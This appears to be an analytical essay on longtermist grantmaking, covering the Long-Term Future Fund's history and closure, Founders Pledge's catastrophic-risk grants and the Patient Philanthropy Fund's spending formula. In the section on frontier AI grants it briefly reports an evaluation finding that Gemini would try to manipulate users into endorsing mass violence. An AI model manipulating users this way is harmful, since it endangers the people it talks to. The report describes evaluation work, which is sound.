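The managers' second recommendation was $20,000 for a former workshop instructor who was recovering from burnout and wanted to help others avoid it. It did not meet the Centre's legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version, which the Centre declined because it was outside the fund's historical scope. Some commenters agreed that the movement should support people who burn out, but thought this was the wrong fund for it. One commenter suggested that a shared house in Blackpool, which lodged people working on such projects for about $7,500 a year each, could do the same for less.

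Private donors ended up paying for both the novels and the instructor, the only two recommended projects that did not receive the fund's money. Another commenter estimated that 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth 73% of the money, were grants that nobody else would have found or made, assuming that every project run by an individual would otherwise have gone unfunded. The donors may have learned of the two projects from the fund, so it could still deserve credit for finding them, but the true share was probably lower than 73%.

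The most serious objection was about personal networks. Habryka had explained that some plans looked good but that he lacked the time to assess the applicants, which tilted the grants towards people the managers already knew something about. Commenters replied that a fund should not hire managers who have no time to assess strangers, and one suggested judging proposals without names. Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote about, and that what counted was a referral from someone with good judgement or a record of sensible public discussion. Checking a complete stranger took five to ten extra hours, and he estimated that doing this properly would have added 250 to 500 hours to the round.

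At $100 an hour, 500 hours would have cost $50,000, or about 5% of the money recommended. Another commenter had proposed spending about that share on support staff. The price seems reasonable, so money was not the obstacle. Habryka thought that nearly everyone who had shown good judgement in this field already had a demanding job, and that requiring more hours would drive away the best managers. He may have been right that the final decisions needed such people, but a less expert assistant could have interviewed strangers and checked their references.

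### Sempere's review of the early grants

Habryka did not plan to follow up on the grants systematically. He expected to look at results only when grantees applied again, which would leave out anyone who gave up. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, who later questioned Longview's public fund at its launch, followed up on the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019 in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Those grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

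Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee, and occasionally wrote to one. He then compared what he found with what one might have expected from the grant. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. One April 2019 grantee, Ozzie Gooen, had suggested the project.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
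| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | |

Sempere published two of the assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos explaining AI safety. In the two years after the grant, Miles made nine videos, which averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the viewers went on to do anything. The other covered a $50,000 grant to an events venue in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. The venue's organiser reported that the money kept it open until 2020, when it began to support itself.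 Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, though he does not read Russian and relied largely on the organiser's account.

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and was somewhat disappointed, but thought it might be about right for a fund taking risks. The result depends heavily on the six grants with little information. The share of money that went to projects that met or beat expectations is about 41% if all six failed and 76% if all six succeeded. The actual share is probably in between, because Sempere found that some grantees with nothing online had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

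The ratings are also relative to expectations, so a grant from which one expected little could count as a success. The review did not try to measure whether any of the work made a catastrophe less likely. Sempere kept most of his assessments private, partly because a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That seems fair to the grantees, although it leaves donors unable to check his judgements. He also found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were significantly more successful. A fund that selected strictly on this basis would favour applicants who can afford to work unpaid first.

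### Growth and the turn to AI

After 2020 the fund grew quickly. In calendar year 2022 it made about 250 grants worth about $10 million.

| Period | Grants | Money | Average grant | Money per month | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3M | $38,000 | $0.1M | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2M | $37,000 | $0.8M | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4M | $38,000 | $0.5M | 19% |

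The average grant hardly changed, so the fund grew by making more grants. The last two rows of the table cover 27 months and account for half of all the money the fund has given. Grants were easiest to get in 2022. The acceptance rate then fell by half during the 2023 funding shortage, when Open Philanthropy temporarily matched other donors' gifts.

The fund supported a narrower range of work as it grew. In 2022 it still gave $200,000 to three engineers building Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events, and $71,000 for a study of how American regulators might treat such markets. It also supported biosecurity research, but most of the money went to AI. In December 2023 its managers launched a second fund only for AI, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). ARM Fund's *Grants* lists earlier AI grants from the Long-Term Future Fund as examples of what donors could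 expect, including $231,608 for surveys of public and expert opinion on AI. According to Parikh, the older fund's remit was still broadly longtermist by 2026, but its grants had mostly been about AI risk for several years.

One manager said in 2023 that the fund had made too many biosecurity grants. A colleague replied that the grants had been reasonable while money was plentiful, and that excellent biosecurity projects still deserved support. The fund's shift towards AI probably had as much to do with who managed it and who applied as with any decision. About half or more of roughly 200 sampled applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, whose interest was moving towards AI. The managers mostly worked on AI and did not seek out projects in other fields.

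### What later grants achieved

Nobody seems to have repeated Sempere's exercise for the larger rounds that followed. The managers said in 2023 that they were arranging outside evaluations of grants for people learning new skills. Most of the other evidence comes from the managers' own reports, and Zhang warned that the grants they highlighted were unlikely to be typical.

Several of those grants went well. In June 2022, when junior researchers had few other ways to try AI safety work, the fund gave $316,000 to MATS. Bergal counts that grant among the fund's great ones, along with those to Manifold and Miles. The fund was Miles's first significant supporter and gave him another $121,575 in 2023 or early 2024. By then his videos typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, but he had made none for about a year before releasing a long one.

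Zhang's view of the Manifold grant shows how hard such questions are to settle, even afterwards. In early 2022 he backed the engineers more than the product. They built quickly, and many people in the movement used the site. In June 2023 he was still broadly glad of the grant but more confused about its value, because $200,000 had become much harder to replace.

The managers also disagreed with outsiders about the science. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years and supported Hoagy Cunningham on the same project, which used sparse autoencoders, a method of splitting a language model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Anthropic, a leading AI company, published similar research at around the same time. Zhang, who is not an expert in the subject, thought the two efforts together were among the most meaningful advances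 in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's evidence was good enough for others to build on and the independent team's was not. If so, the fund mostly paid for a weaker version of something that would have happened anyway. However, Zhang believed some independent researchers the fund had supported in this area later got jobs at Anthropic.

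A much smaller grant, $1,500 to Joshua Clymer, had a clearer result. He used it to rent computer chips and test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. They often did not, even when they could probably have answered correctly. A separate $40,000 grant paid two researchers to turn online posts about steering language models into academic papers. The aim was to publish in a conference or journal, but at the time of the fund's report their two papers were still preprints.

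The fund kept supporting Turner for years. By 2023 he had received at least three more personal grants of about $30,000 each, a team he led had received $115,411, and the managers had approved another $220,000 for a year of his work. Habryka still disagreed with most of Turner's research directions, yet called these probably among the fund's best recent grants. He thought work that showed he was partly wrong was more worth encouraging than work whose effects he could already predict. This is a good reason for a fund to support work its managers disagree with. It also makes Habryka's judgement of the grants hard to test, because he could count either agreement or disagreement with his own views in a grantee's favour.

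### Slow replies and private grants

On its application form, the fund promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. From January 2022 to April 2023 the median reply took 29 days, so about half of applicants waited longer than four weeks. Bergal gave an average of 54 days over the fund's whole history, which suggests that a few people waited a very long time. During the shortage the managers put on hold about 40% of the grants they wanted to make, and did not tell everyone affected. One person who had applied in April 2023 wrote to the fund twice over four months and got no reply until complaining in public.

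One commenter told the managers that they could not "get it together on a basic level". Zhang called this very fair, but Parikh disagreed because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone with long experience of charity fundraising guessed that answering in two months was faster than about 80% of institutional funders. This is a reasonable defence for funders of established charities, which usually have reserves, but a weaker one for a fund whose applicants were often individuals deciding whether to take another job.

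Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and traced the problem to the fund's structure. Part-time managers with no boss could plan around three busy periods a year, but open applications gave them hundreds of separate deadlines. The chair had to assign applications, chase colleagues and check their decisions, so every application depended on one person. Hiring less experienced managers had not helped, because she felt obliged to reread the applications they had assessed.

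A former manager drew the opposite lesson, that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. The former manager wrote that busy experts rely on people they know, so the fund easily supported effective altruists and missed promising outsiders. New organisations with large budgets also took too long to assess. The former manager had left to deal with the aftermath of FTX's collapse and did not return, partly because of doubts about a system that moved money mainly within one social circle with little supervision. This criticism is stronger evidence than the similar complaints of 2019 because it came from someone who had made the grants.

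The fund was also becoming less open. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports so that managers could spend the time on applications, and also let grantees ask for privacy. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. Over the next 11 months, private or anonymous grants made up more than a fifth of the money granted. Bergal thought the change brought in better projects. A critic pointed out that when Open Philanthropy keeps a grant secret, its main donors can still find out about it, whereas donors to a public fund cannot.

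Secrecy is sometimes necessary. One anonymous grantee received $17,000 to look for security weaknesses in new biotechnology, and publishing the details might have helped someone exploit them. But Zhang came to suspect that some people asked for privacy only because having their funding source made public can be a nuisance, and became slightly more sceptical of such grants. The fund could have limited privacy to dangerous research and people with a personal reason, and named everyone else.

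### The closure

Zhang mentioned in 2023 that people had been discussing replacing the fund since at least early 2022. On August 11, 2026, the managers announced that they were closing the fund. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the same date for the launch of its successor. Parikh, speaking for himself, gave three reasons for the closure.

One reason was that other funders had arrived. In 2017 few of them made grants for AI safety, but by 2026 several had large programmes for research, policy and people changing careers. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a manager's earlier appeal for donations, had described the fund as one of the only organisations serving early-stage researchers outside the big laboratories, people moving into the field, and unusual projects that needed a fast answer. EA Funds still believes that there are too few funders for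 small new projects, so it started a successor.

Another reason was that the managers had better uses for their time. Parikh thought the field's main problem was noticing important, underrated ideas and acting on them quickly, and he did not think more hours spent reading applications would solve it. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons.

The last was legal friction. Most of the fund's grants caused the Centre for Effective Altruism no difficulty, but many of those that most excited Parikh went to individuals, to companies or to work close to politics. These took disproportionate time and exposed the Centre to legal or reputational risk, so he was deciding what to consider based on what the Centre could handle. He called this a reasonable trade for the Centre to make, but not one he wanted to make himself. The Centre is working on easier procedures for the new fund, but the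 fund may still run into the same problem.

Parikh wrote that he and the other managers had decided to step back and that closing the fund was the right move, while EA Funds, in announcing the successor, wrote that it had agreed with the team to wind the fund down. EA Funds' page for the fund, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, states that "EA Funds has chosen to close down" the fund and launch another in its place, and does not mention the managers' departure.

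Both accounts can be true, since managers can resign but only the organisation that owns a fund can close it. There is no sign of an open quarrel. But a donor who read only the short notice would think EA Funds had replaced one product with another, and would not learn that the managers whose judgement they had trusted had chosen to leave. Parikh's version is more informative and probably closer to the order of events.

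About $3.7 million remained. The managers decided to give about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the successor as a starting grant. They reasoned that donors had trusted them in particular, so they should choose most of the remaining grants themselves. They also did not want to lower their standards to spend the money quickly. At the fund's usual grant size, $2.8 million would pay for about 65 grants.

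This seems a fair reading of what recent donors wanted. It is less clearly fair to donors who gave years earlier with pandemics in mind, because most of the balance will go to work on AI, though the fund had long been moving toward AI.

Habryka managed the fund and had founded the platform that would receive much of its money. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Lightcone agreed to waive its usual 5% fee, which would have come to as much as $140,000. A commenter approved, but pointed out that the fee was the smaller issue. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Donors could recognise this more easily if the managers named the person behind each of the last grants and that person's ties to the recipient, as Habryka and Zhu did in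 2019.

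## Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund grew out of the effective altruism movement. Founders Pledge recruits people who own part of a company, whatever causes they care about, though anyone can give to its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. The fund's record is some evidence of how much business founders will give to reduce these risks when the same organisation also lets them fund climate policy, vaccines and deworming.

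### Promising money before it exists

Founders Pledge members promise charity a share of what they earn from an exit, which means selling their company or their stake in it. A member who promises 5% and later sells a stake for $20 million gives $1 million, while a member whose company fails gives nothing. After an exit, members can put the money into a donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge, invest it tax-free while they decide where to give it, and ask for research and one-to-one advice. Joining is free, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*.

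Founders Pledge's *Give more, better* (2026), a brochure for the donor-advised fund, puts the total pledged at over $12 billion by March 2026 and the total donated at more than $1.8 billion. Two other Founders Pledge documents give different totals for donations: *Funding high-impact global change* (2026) reports over $1.7 billion, and *Change and Continuity* reports more than $2 billion. Using the $1.8 billion figure, members have donated about 15% of what they pledged. This is weak evidence of whether they keep their pledges, because a pledge falls due only when the member sells.

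A single pledge can be very large. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, launched the AI company Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion. He pledged all the money he makes from his shares, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). If he owned a fifth of the company, the pledge would be worth about $1 billion on paper, though its actual value won't be known until he sells.

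Members can give to any charity. At most $493 million (29%) of the $1.7 billion they have donated has gone to charities and funds that Founders Pledge recommends. The share seems to be rising. In 2025 members gave almost $298 million, and $196 million went to recommended charities and funds, though the $196 million may include gifts from non-members.

Founders Pledge's *Unlocking extraordinary impact* gives operating expenses of $11.6 million for 2025 and over 70 staff. Donors cover these costs separately, so the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund can pass on every dollar it receives. Members paid over 30% of the expenses in 2024. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $4 million in general support over two years in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)* (2025). Spread evenly, that is $2 million a year, about a sixth of the 2025 expenses.

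### Why so little reaches catastrophic risks

In 2025 the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted about $1.7 million, less than 1% of the $196 million. The Climate Fund granted $38.8 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing climate damage*. The figures for donations don't support the conclusion that entrepreneurs care 23 times as much about the climate as about pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

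One anonymous donor has given about 84% of all the money the Climate Fund has received. Founders Pledge's *$50M Anonymous Donation To Climate Fund Bolsters Credibility* (2025) records gifts of $40 million in April 2024 and $50 million in June 2025, and its *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) adds $60 million from the same donor. The fund took in $55 million in 2025, of which roughly $5 million came from other donors. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund took in $8.3 million that year. Founders Pledge has not said how many people gave it, and one or two large donors may account for most of it too.

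The Climate Fund also aims to spend every donation within a year, whereas most of the catastrophic-risk fund's $8.3 million was still unspent in December. By 2025 its grants were therefore limited mainly by how fast its managers could find and develop projects.

Members also give outside the fund. According to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*, they gave $30.3 million to charities tackling global risks in 2023, of which only $9.2 million went to recommended projects. The fund itself granted $322,170. One of members' larger direct gifts was $868,000 for forecasting research, including a 2022 tournament in which skilled forecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of human catastrophes and disagreed widely.

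Members still favour climate. The whole catastrophic-risk programme, including the Patient Philanthropy Fund and members' direct gifts, received $10.8 million in 2025, a fifth of what the Climate Fund received. This may be partly because entrepreneurs like results they can count. Founders Pledge expects its 2025 health grants to protect 29.8 million children from parasitic worms and enrol 736,000 infants in vaccination programmes, but it cannot offer comparable figures for a dialogue about nuclear weapons. In a testimonial in Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the investor Erik Byrenius says he focused on charities with proven short-term results until Founders Pledge made the case for uncertain projects with large potential benefits. A single testimonial chosen by Founders Pledge is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the difference in giving.

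### Great powers first

The fund made its first grants in 2023. In its launch announcement, Founders Pledge offered the fund to both longtermists and other donors.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* bases all of this work on the thesis that cooperation between great powers is "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology". The United States, China and Russia own most of the world's nuclear weapons, and the United States and China lead in AI. If each expects the others to race ahead, none can easily slow down, share warnings about a new pathogen or accept inspections.

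"Precondition" is too strong. Better masks or a lamp that kills airborne germs would save lives even if the three governments never spoke, and the fund has supported advocacy for protective equipment in national stockpiles. It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that most safeguards work better when rivals cooperate.

The thesis also depends on unofficial talks producing cooperation. MacArthur's evaluators found that such talks kept communication open but seldom changed much else. Founders Pledge can show that its money makes talks happen. Pacific Forum, a research institute, ran the only US–China dialogue devoted to strategic nuclear issues until it lost its US government funding in 2019. In 2023, Founders Pledge advised outside donors to give Pacific Forum $200,000, and the participants then met in person for the first time in five years. That same year, its members gave $160,000 for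 a dialogue in Beijing that drew up proposals for the Biden–Xi summit a month later. It is unknown whether either meeting affected what the governments did.

The better argument for funding unofficial diplomacy is that it receives little money. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropy gives only $1 million to $4 million a year in total to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. Six of the fund's ten grants in 2025 supported such talks, and those six totaled $930,000. If the estimate is right, that is at least 23% of the field's annual funding, and a donor can change which talks take place with less than $1 million.

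| Recipient in 2025 | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | How to end a nuclear war | $400,000 |
| Pacific Forum | New US–China–Russia dialogue on nuclear weapons and strategy | $250,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | AI dialogue with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $250,000 |
| INHR | US–China talks on AI and biosecurity | $200,000 |
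| Institute for Progress | Government placement on AI and biosecurity | $150,000 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Planning for US–China talks on very advanced AI | $140,000 |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | Teaching arms control negotiators about AI | $100,000 |
| Tarbell Center | About 14 news stories on AI and a journalist's salary | $100,000 |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | Briefing US officials on the results of talks with China | $50,000 |
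| Inter Mediate | Talks among linked pairs of nuclear states | $40,000 |

The grant for talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fits the thesis a little less well, since those three are not America's rivals. Founders Pledge reasons that any agreement on AI would need them because they control much of the equipment needed to make advanced AI chips, and that no standing forum brought them together. The Inter Mediate grant came through the nuclear consortium that Founders Pledge started with Longview and others.

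### Creating projects that do not exist

The fund does not generally take applications. According to *Founders Pledge*, its profile on a donation website, the managers ask charities not to send unsolicited proposals, and they review possible grants about once a quarter. They look for projects themselves, and when they find a gap that nobody is working on, they recruit a team, help design the work and provide the initial funding. Founders Pledge calls this active grantmaking.

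One result is the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks. American institutes run many unofficial dialogues with rival states but do not coordinate them, so some topics get several dialogues and others none. After current and former policymakers complained about this in 2024, Founders Pledge designed a twice-yearly meeting with the US National Academy of Sciences, where organisers and officials could share information, and gave $429,000 to start it. Other funders have since joined, which is a good sign because they did not come up with the idea and have less reason to favour it.

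The fund and six members also gave $550,000 to launch Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for all kinds of catastrophes. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* credits Global Shield with working with Congress to require a new review of plans for keeping the government running in an emergency. It also notes that the research organisation RAND published an assessment of catastrophic risk after Global Shield's September 2024 summit. The required review is a concrete achievement, but RAND's assessment may have had nothing to do with the summit.

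### From a report on nuclear war to a $400,000 grant

The fund's largest grant of 2025 began as research by Christian Ruhl, who managed the fund at the time. Ruhl wrote a guide to nuclear risk for philanthropists, arguing that nearly all the effort in the field goes into preventing a nuclear war and very little into limiting one that has started. Specialists call the second kind of work "right of boom" because it falls to the right of the explosion on a timeline.

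Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon, and a 40% chance that the fighting then grows into a full-scale nuclear war. Cutting either number by a tenth lowers the yearly chance of full-scale war from 0.4% to 0.36%. Preventing the first use also averts the smaller war, so it does more good for the same money. Ruhl's case for work on what happens after the first explosion depends on progress there being much cheaper, because so few people have tried.

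Ruhl also studied the hotlines that rival governments are supposed to use in a crisis, and published an article in 2024 on why the US–China line does not work. Hotlines matter for the same argument because two leaders who both want to stop after a few explosions still need a way to reach each other and a reason to believe what they hear.

Founders Pledge then worked with Jeffrey Lewis of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, to turn the research into a proposal. The fund made the grant in May 2025 for a one-year project of research and policy advocacy. The project covers communication during a war, ways to end one, and "dead hand" systems, which could launch a country's weapons after an attack has killed its leaders. It also covers how AI agents might affect such a crisis and whether AI could help with the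 negotiations.

A critic could object that leaders may be readier to start a nuclear war if it looks stoppable. Planners could reply that the danger already exists, since some governments have plans for limited nuclear use, and that a working telephone line is unlikely to encourage anyone to start a war. The objection applies more to published plans for limited war than to better communications, so the value of the grant depends partly on which of these it mostly produces.

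Active grantmaking also has a weakness here. The person who developed the idea argued for it in public and ran the fund that paid for it, and the fund helped write the proposal it then approved, so nobody involved was well placed to say the idea was bad. The Conclave's later funders provided an outside check, and a second funder for Lewis and Schake's project would do the same.

### Five grants on frontier AI

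In the first half of 2026, the fund shifted its focus to regulators. Founders Pledge argued that governments were gaining the power to test the most advanced AI models but lacked the staff and methods to do it well. The European Union's AI Office was due to begin enforcing rules for these models on August 2, 2026.

| Recipient | Purpose | From the fund | From members |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Tests of whether models manipulate people | $400,000 | $100,000 |
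| Future Matters | Coordination among about 130 organisations | $301,600 | $0 |
| Apart Research | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Polling and press work to defend British AI safety bodies | $100,000 | $0 |
| EvalEval Coalition | Public dashboard of test results | $63,000 | $0 |
| Total | | $964,600 | $200,000 |

Founders Pledge says the fund directed over $1 million, which is true only if one counts the $200,000 that members themselves gave.

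The FAR.AI grant has the clearest evidence behind it. An earlier test by that group found that Google's Gemini model would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google responded by building its own tests, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points. But Google was the only major developer whose safety framework tracked manipulation as a formal capability, so it may have been the company most willing to act on the finding.

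Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* dates the payments to FAR.AI and Apart Research to June 2026, at most two months before enforcement was due to begin. Apart's task force was meant to finish before enforcement began, but it was to run for six months, so it must have either started before the payment arrived or finished late.

The EvalEval grant is the smallest and probably the easiest to judge. Laboratories and researchers test the same model on the same questions and get different scores, because they do not record the testing conditions. The EvalEval coalition, which has about 400 members, wrote a common format for reporting results, and the US government's AI testing centre has adopted it. The grant pays for a website where anyone can compare the scores, and in a year someone can check whether officials use it.

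Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, runs standing groups where organisations working on AI and biosecurity policy share information and agree on strategy. Founders Pledge notes that when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of groups each studied the event separately and sent contradictory messages to the public. Some of this effort was surely wasted, but some of the contradictions may have reflected real disagreement about what governments should do. If all the groups take the same position, they can all make the same mistake. Coordination is safest when it covers facts and timing and leaves the groups free to differ on policy.

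None of the five grants pays for talks between great powers. The managers could argue that Europe's rules bind American companies and that a surviving British institute gives other countries a model, but these are arguments for good regulation in friendly countries, not for getting the United States, China and Russia to cooperate. The fund's AI work has moved some way from its original thesis, which is relevant to donors who gave because of it.

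### Biosecurity and the move to Coefficient

The fund's research on pandemics follows the same pattern as its research on nuclear war. In its report on catastrophic biological risks, Founders Pledge argues that the worst pandemics would do disproportionately more harm than ordinary ones but receive disproportionately little attention. If a pandemic that would kill a thousand times as many people gets a tenth of the money, it gets one ten-thousandth as much per potential death. That is a mistake unless the worse pandemic is about ten thousand times less likely, and nobody knows the odds well enough to be confident that it is.

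Based on this research, Founders Pledge advised outside philanthropists on a grant to launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, apparently the $3 million that the fund lists as seed money for a new organisation in October 2023. The initiative has since released free software that helps synthetic DNA companies check orders for sequences that could be misused. Outside donors also gave $2.5 million to a Carnegie Endowment project in January 2024 on the fund managers' advice. With the Pacific Forum money, these grants total $5.7 million, 60% more than the fund itself granted through 2025.

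Founders Pledge has sometimes overstated the impact of small biosecurity grants. In 2021 its Covid-19 fund gave $15,000 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological programme, which helped develop plans for a new way to finance pandemic preparedness. Founders Pledge writes that the World Bank announced a pandemic fund "as a result". The grant may have helped with some of the planning, but many governments and institutions wanted such a fund after 2020.

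In biosecurity, the programme works mainly with Coefficient Giving to find gaps and new donors, so that the field depends less on any single funder. This is a sensible aim because Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropic funding for catastrophic biosecurity totals tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Coefficient alone committed $65 million in 2025. But the two organisations are close. Coefficient helps pay Founders Pledge's expenses, and Ruhl joined Coefficient's biosecurity team in June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl*. Founders Pledge calls its independence "a strategic asset", which is convincing for nuclear diplomacy, where Coefficient has no programme. In biosecurity, Founders Pledge offers donors a less independent second opinion on Coefficient's judgement.

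The fund's 2025 report lists Ruhl as its co-lead for 2025 and part of 2026. This seems inconsistent with Ruhl's move, unless Ruhl kept a part-time role or the report's dates are wrong by a year. Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* introduced Prescott, a molecular biologist and former US diplomat, as Ruhl's successor. By July 2026 the programme listed Matt Lerner, the head of research, as its lead, along with two other staff but not Prescott. The programme therefore had three leads in little more than a year. No grant in 2025 was for biosecurity alone. The closest were the government placement at the Institute for Progress and part of INHR's talks, both of which also concerned AI.

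### $7.5 million in the bank

Leadership changes may also help explain the fund's finances. The 2024 figures below are the fund's totals minus the figures for the other two years.

| Year | Received | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.5M | $0.3M |
| 2024 | $2.1M | $1.6M |
| 2025 | $8.3M | $1.7M |
| Total | $10.9M | $3.6M |

Donations almost quadrupled in 2025, while grants rose by about 6%. On December 3 the fund held $7,463,410, enough for more than four years of grants at the 2025 rate. That balance is about $110,000 more than the totals imply. Founders Pledge attributes the gap to exchange rates and spending planned for the end of the year.

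Founders Pledge attributes the balance to "strong funding in late 2025". It promised to pay out the vast majority over the coming quarters, and said the fund must be able to respond immediately because crises arrive without warning. An earlier account listed total contributions of $5.1 million, almost twice what the fund's later figures imply for the end of 2024. The most likely reason is that it included gifts from the first months of 2025. If so, more than $2 million arrived early that year, and late donations explain only part of the balance.

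So far, the fund does not seem to be spending as quickly as it promised. The five AI grants used $964,600 of the fund's money, about 13% of the December balance. The fund may have made other grants in early 2026, but in September the most recent one on its list dated from July. The managers could keep a full year of grants at the 2025 rate in reserve for a crisis and still have about $5.8 million to spend.

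Holding that money reduces the good it can do if good opportunities are disappearing. Suppose a grant on AI policy loses a fifth of its value with each year of delay, because laws get written and companies settle into habits. Then waiting a year to spend $5.8 million wastes the equivalent of about $1.2 million, most of what the fund granted in 2025. But the fund could also spend too quickly. Three people who design many of their own projects cannot quadruple their grants in a few months without funding weaker ones, and a bad dialogue or a careless campaign can do harm as well as waste money.

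The fund probably needed more staff before it needed more donations. Until it hires them, a new gift may go unspent for some time, behind the $7.5 million already waiting. Donors who want their money used sooner could ask the managers which projects are ready and fund those directly, as members did with the $200,000 for FAR.AI and Apart Research.

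## The Patient Philanthropy Fund and the choice between giving now and later

Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund deliberately leaves money unspent, investing donations so that it can give more, or give better, years or even centuries from now. By contrast, Founders Pledge did not plan to leave so much of its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund unspent.

Benjamin Franklin tried something similar when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, for the cities to invest and spend 200 years after his death. In 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to the 2020 report on "investing to give" that persuaded Founders Pledge to create its fund. The same gift produced more than twice as much in Boston as in Philadelphia, and nobody knows what the £2,000 would have achieved if spent in Franklin's own time.

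### Why waiting might pay

The modern case for waiting owes most to Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, who explained it in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*. Money invested at 7% a year grows about 750,000-fold in 200 years, but helping people also gets more expensive as they grow richer. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether investments grow faster than the cost of doing good. Trammell thinks they usually do, because most people are impatient.

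*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* calculates how much a patient donor could gain by waiting. RPTP, the rate of pure time preference, is how much less people care about their own welfare merely because it comes later. Suppose investments return 7% a year. If investors were perfectly patient, this would imply that a unit of welfare costs about 7% more next year than this year. But if they care 2% less about next year, the cost rises by only about 5%. A donor who cares equally about both years could then produce about 2% more welfare by waiting a year. After a century, the same gift would do about 6.6 times as much good.

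In some causes, such as political campaigning, a donor's share of all the money matters more than the amount, so waiting helps less. If returns beat economic growth by two percentage points a year, waiting 200 years multiplies a donor's share of world wealth by about 52, far less than the 750,000-fold growth in the amount.

Trammell also expects later donors to know more, and doubts that now is the most important time to spend. He didn't think COVID-19 was such a time, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. He thinks patient donors should wait until they are rich enough to do more about such a crisis, or until a crisis threatens unusually lasting harm.

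### What share to spend each year

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the usual formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928 and, in this form, to Trammell. The formula uses three numbers. The first, r, is the return on investments. The second, δ, is the discount rate, meaning the yearly chance that the money stops being useful, for instance because humanity dies out, a government seizes the fund or its trustees change their aims. It does not mean that future people matter less, a view Ramsey called "ethically indefensible". The third, η, measures how quickly extra spending loses value. When η is 1, every doubling of the budget does the same amount of additional good.

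Moving a dollar to next year earns r but risks δ, so the gain from waiting is r − δ. The funder should keep moving money into later years until budgets there are so large that an extra dollar does correspondingly less good. This happens when spending grows by (r − δ)/η a year. If the funder spends a fixed share s of the fund each year, the fund grows at r − s, and so does its spending. Setting the two growth rates equal gives the best share:

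s = r − (r − δ)/η

When η is 1, the returns cancel out and the best share to spend each year is δ. A funder who estimates the yearly risk at 1% should then spend 1% of its fund a year.

Two hypothetical funders each have $10 million invested at 5% after inflation, and both set η to 1. One uses a discount rate of 0.1% and the other 2%.

| Years from now | Fund at 0.1% | Yearly spending | Fund at 2% | Yearly spending |
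|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10M | $10,000 | $10M | $200,000 |
| 50 | $116M | $116,000 | $45M | $896,000 |
| 100 | $1.3B | $1.3M | $201M | $4.0M |
| 200 | $180B | $180M | $4.0B | $81M |

The patient funder spends less every year for about 158 years. If a fund's real risk of failing or losing its purpose is 0.5% a year, it has only about a 45% chance of lasting that long with its purpose intact. Trammell's rough guess for institutions designed to last is 0.5%, so an annual risk of 0.1% is probably lower than any real fund could justify.

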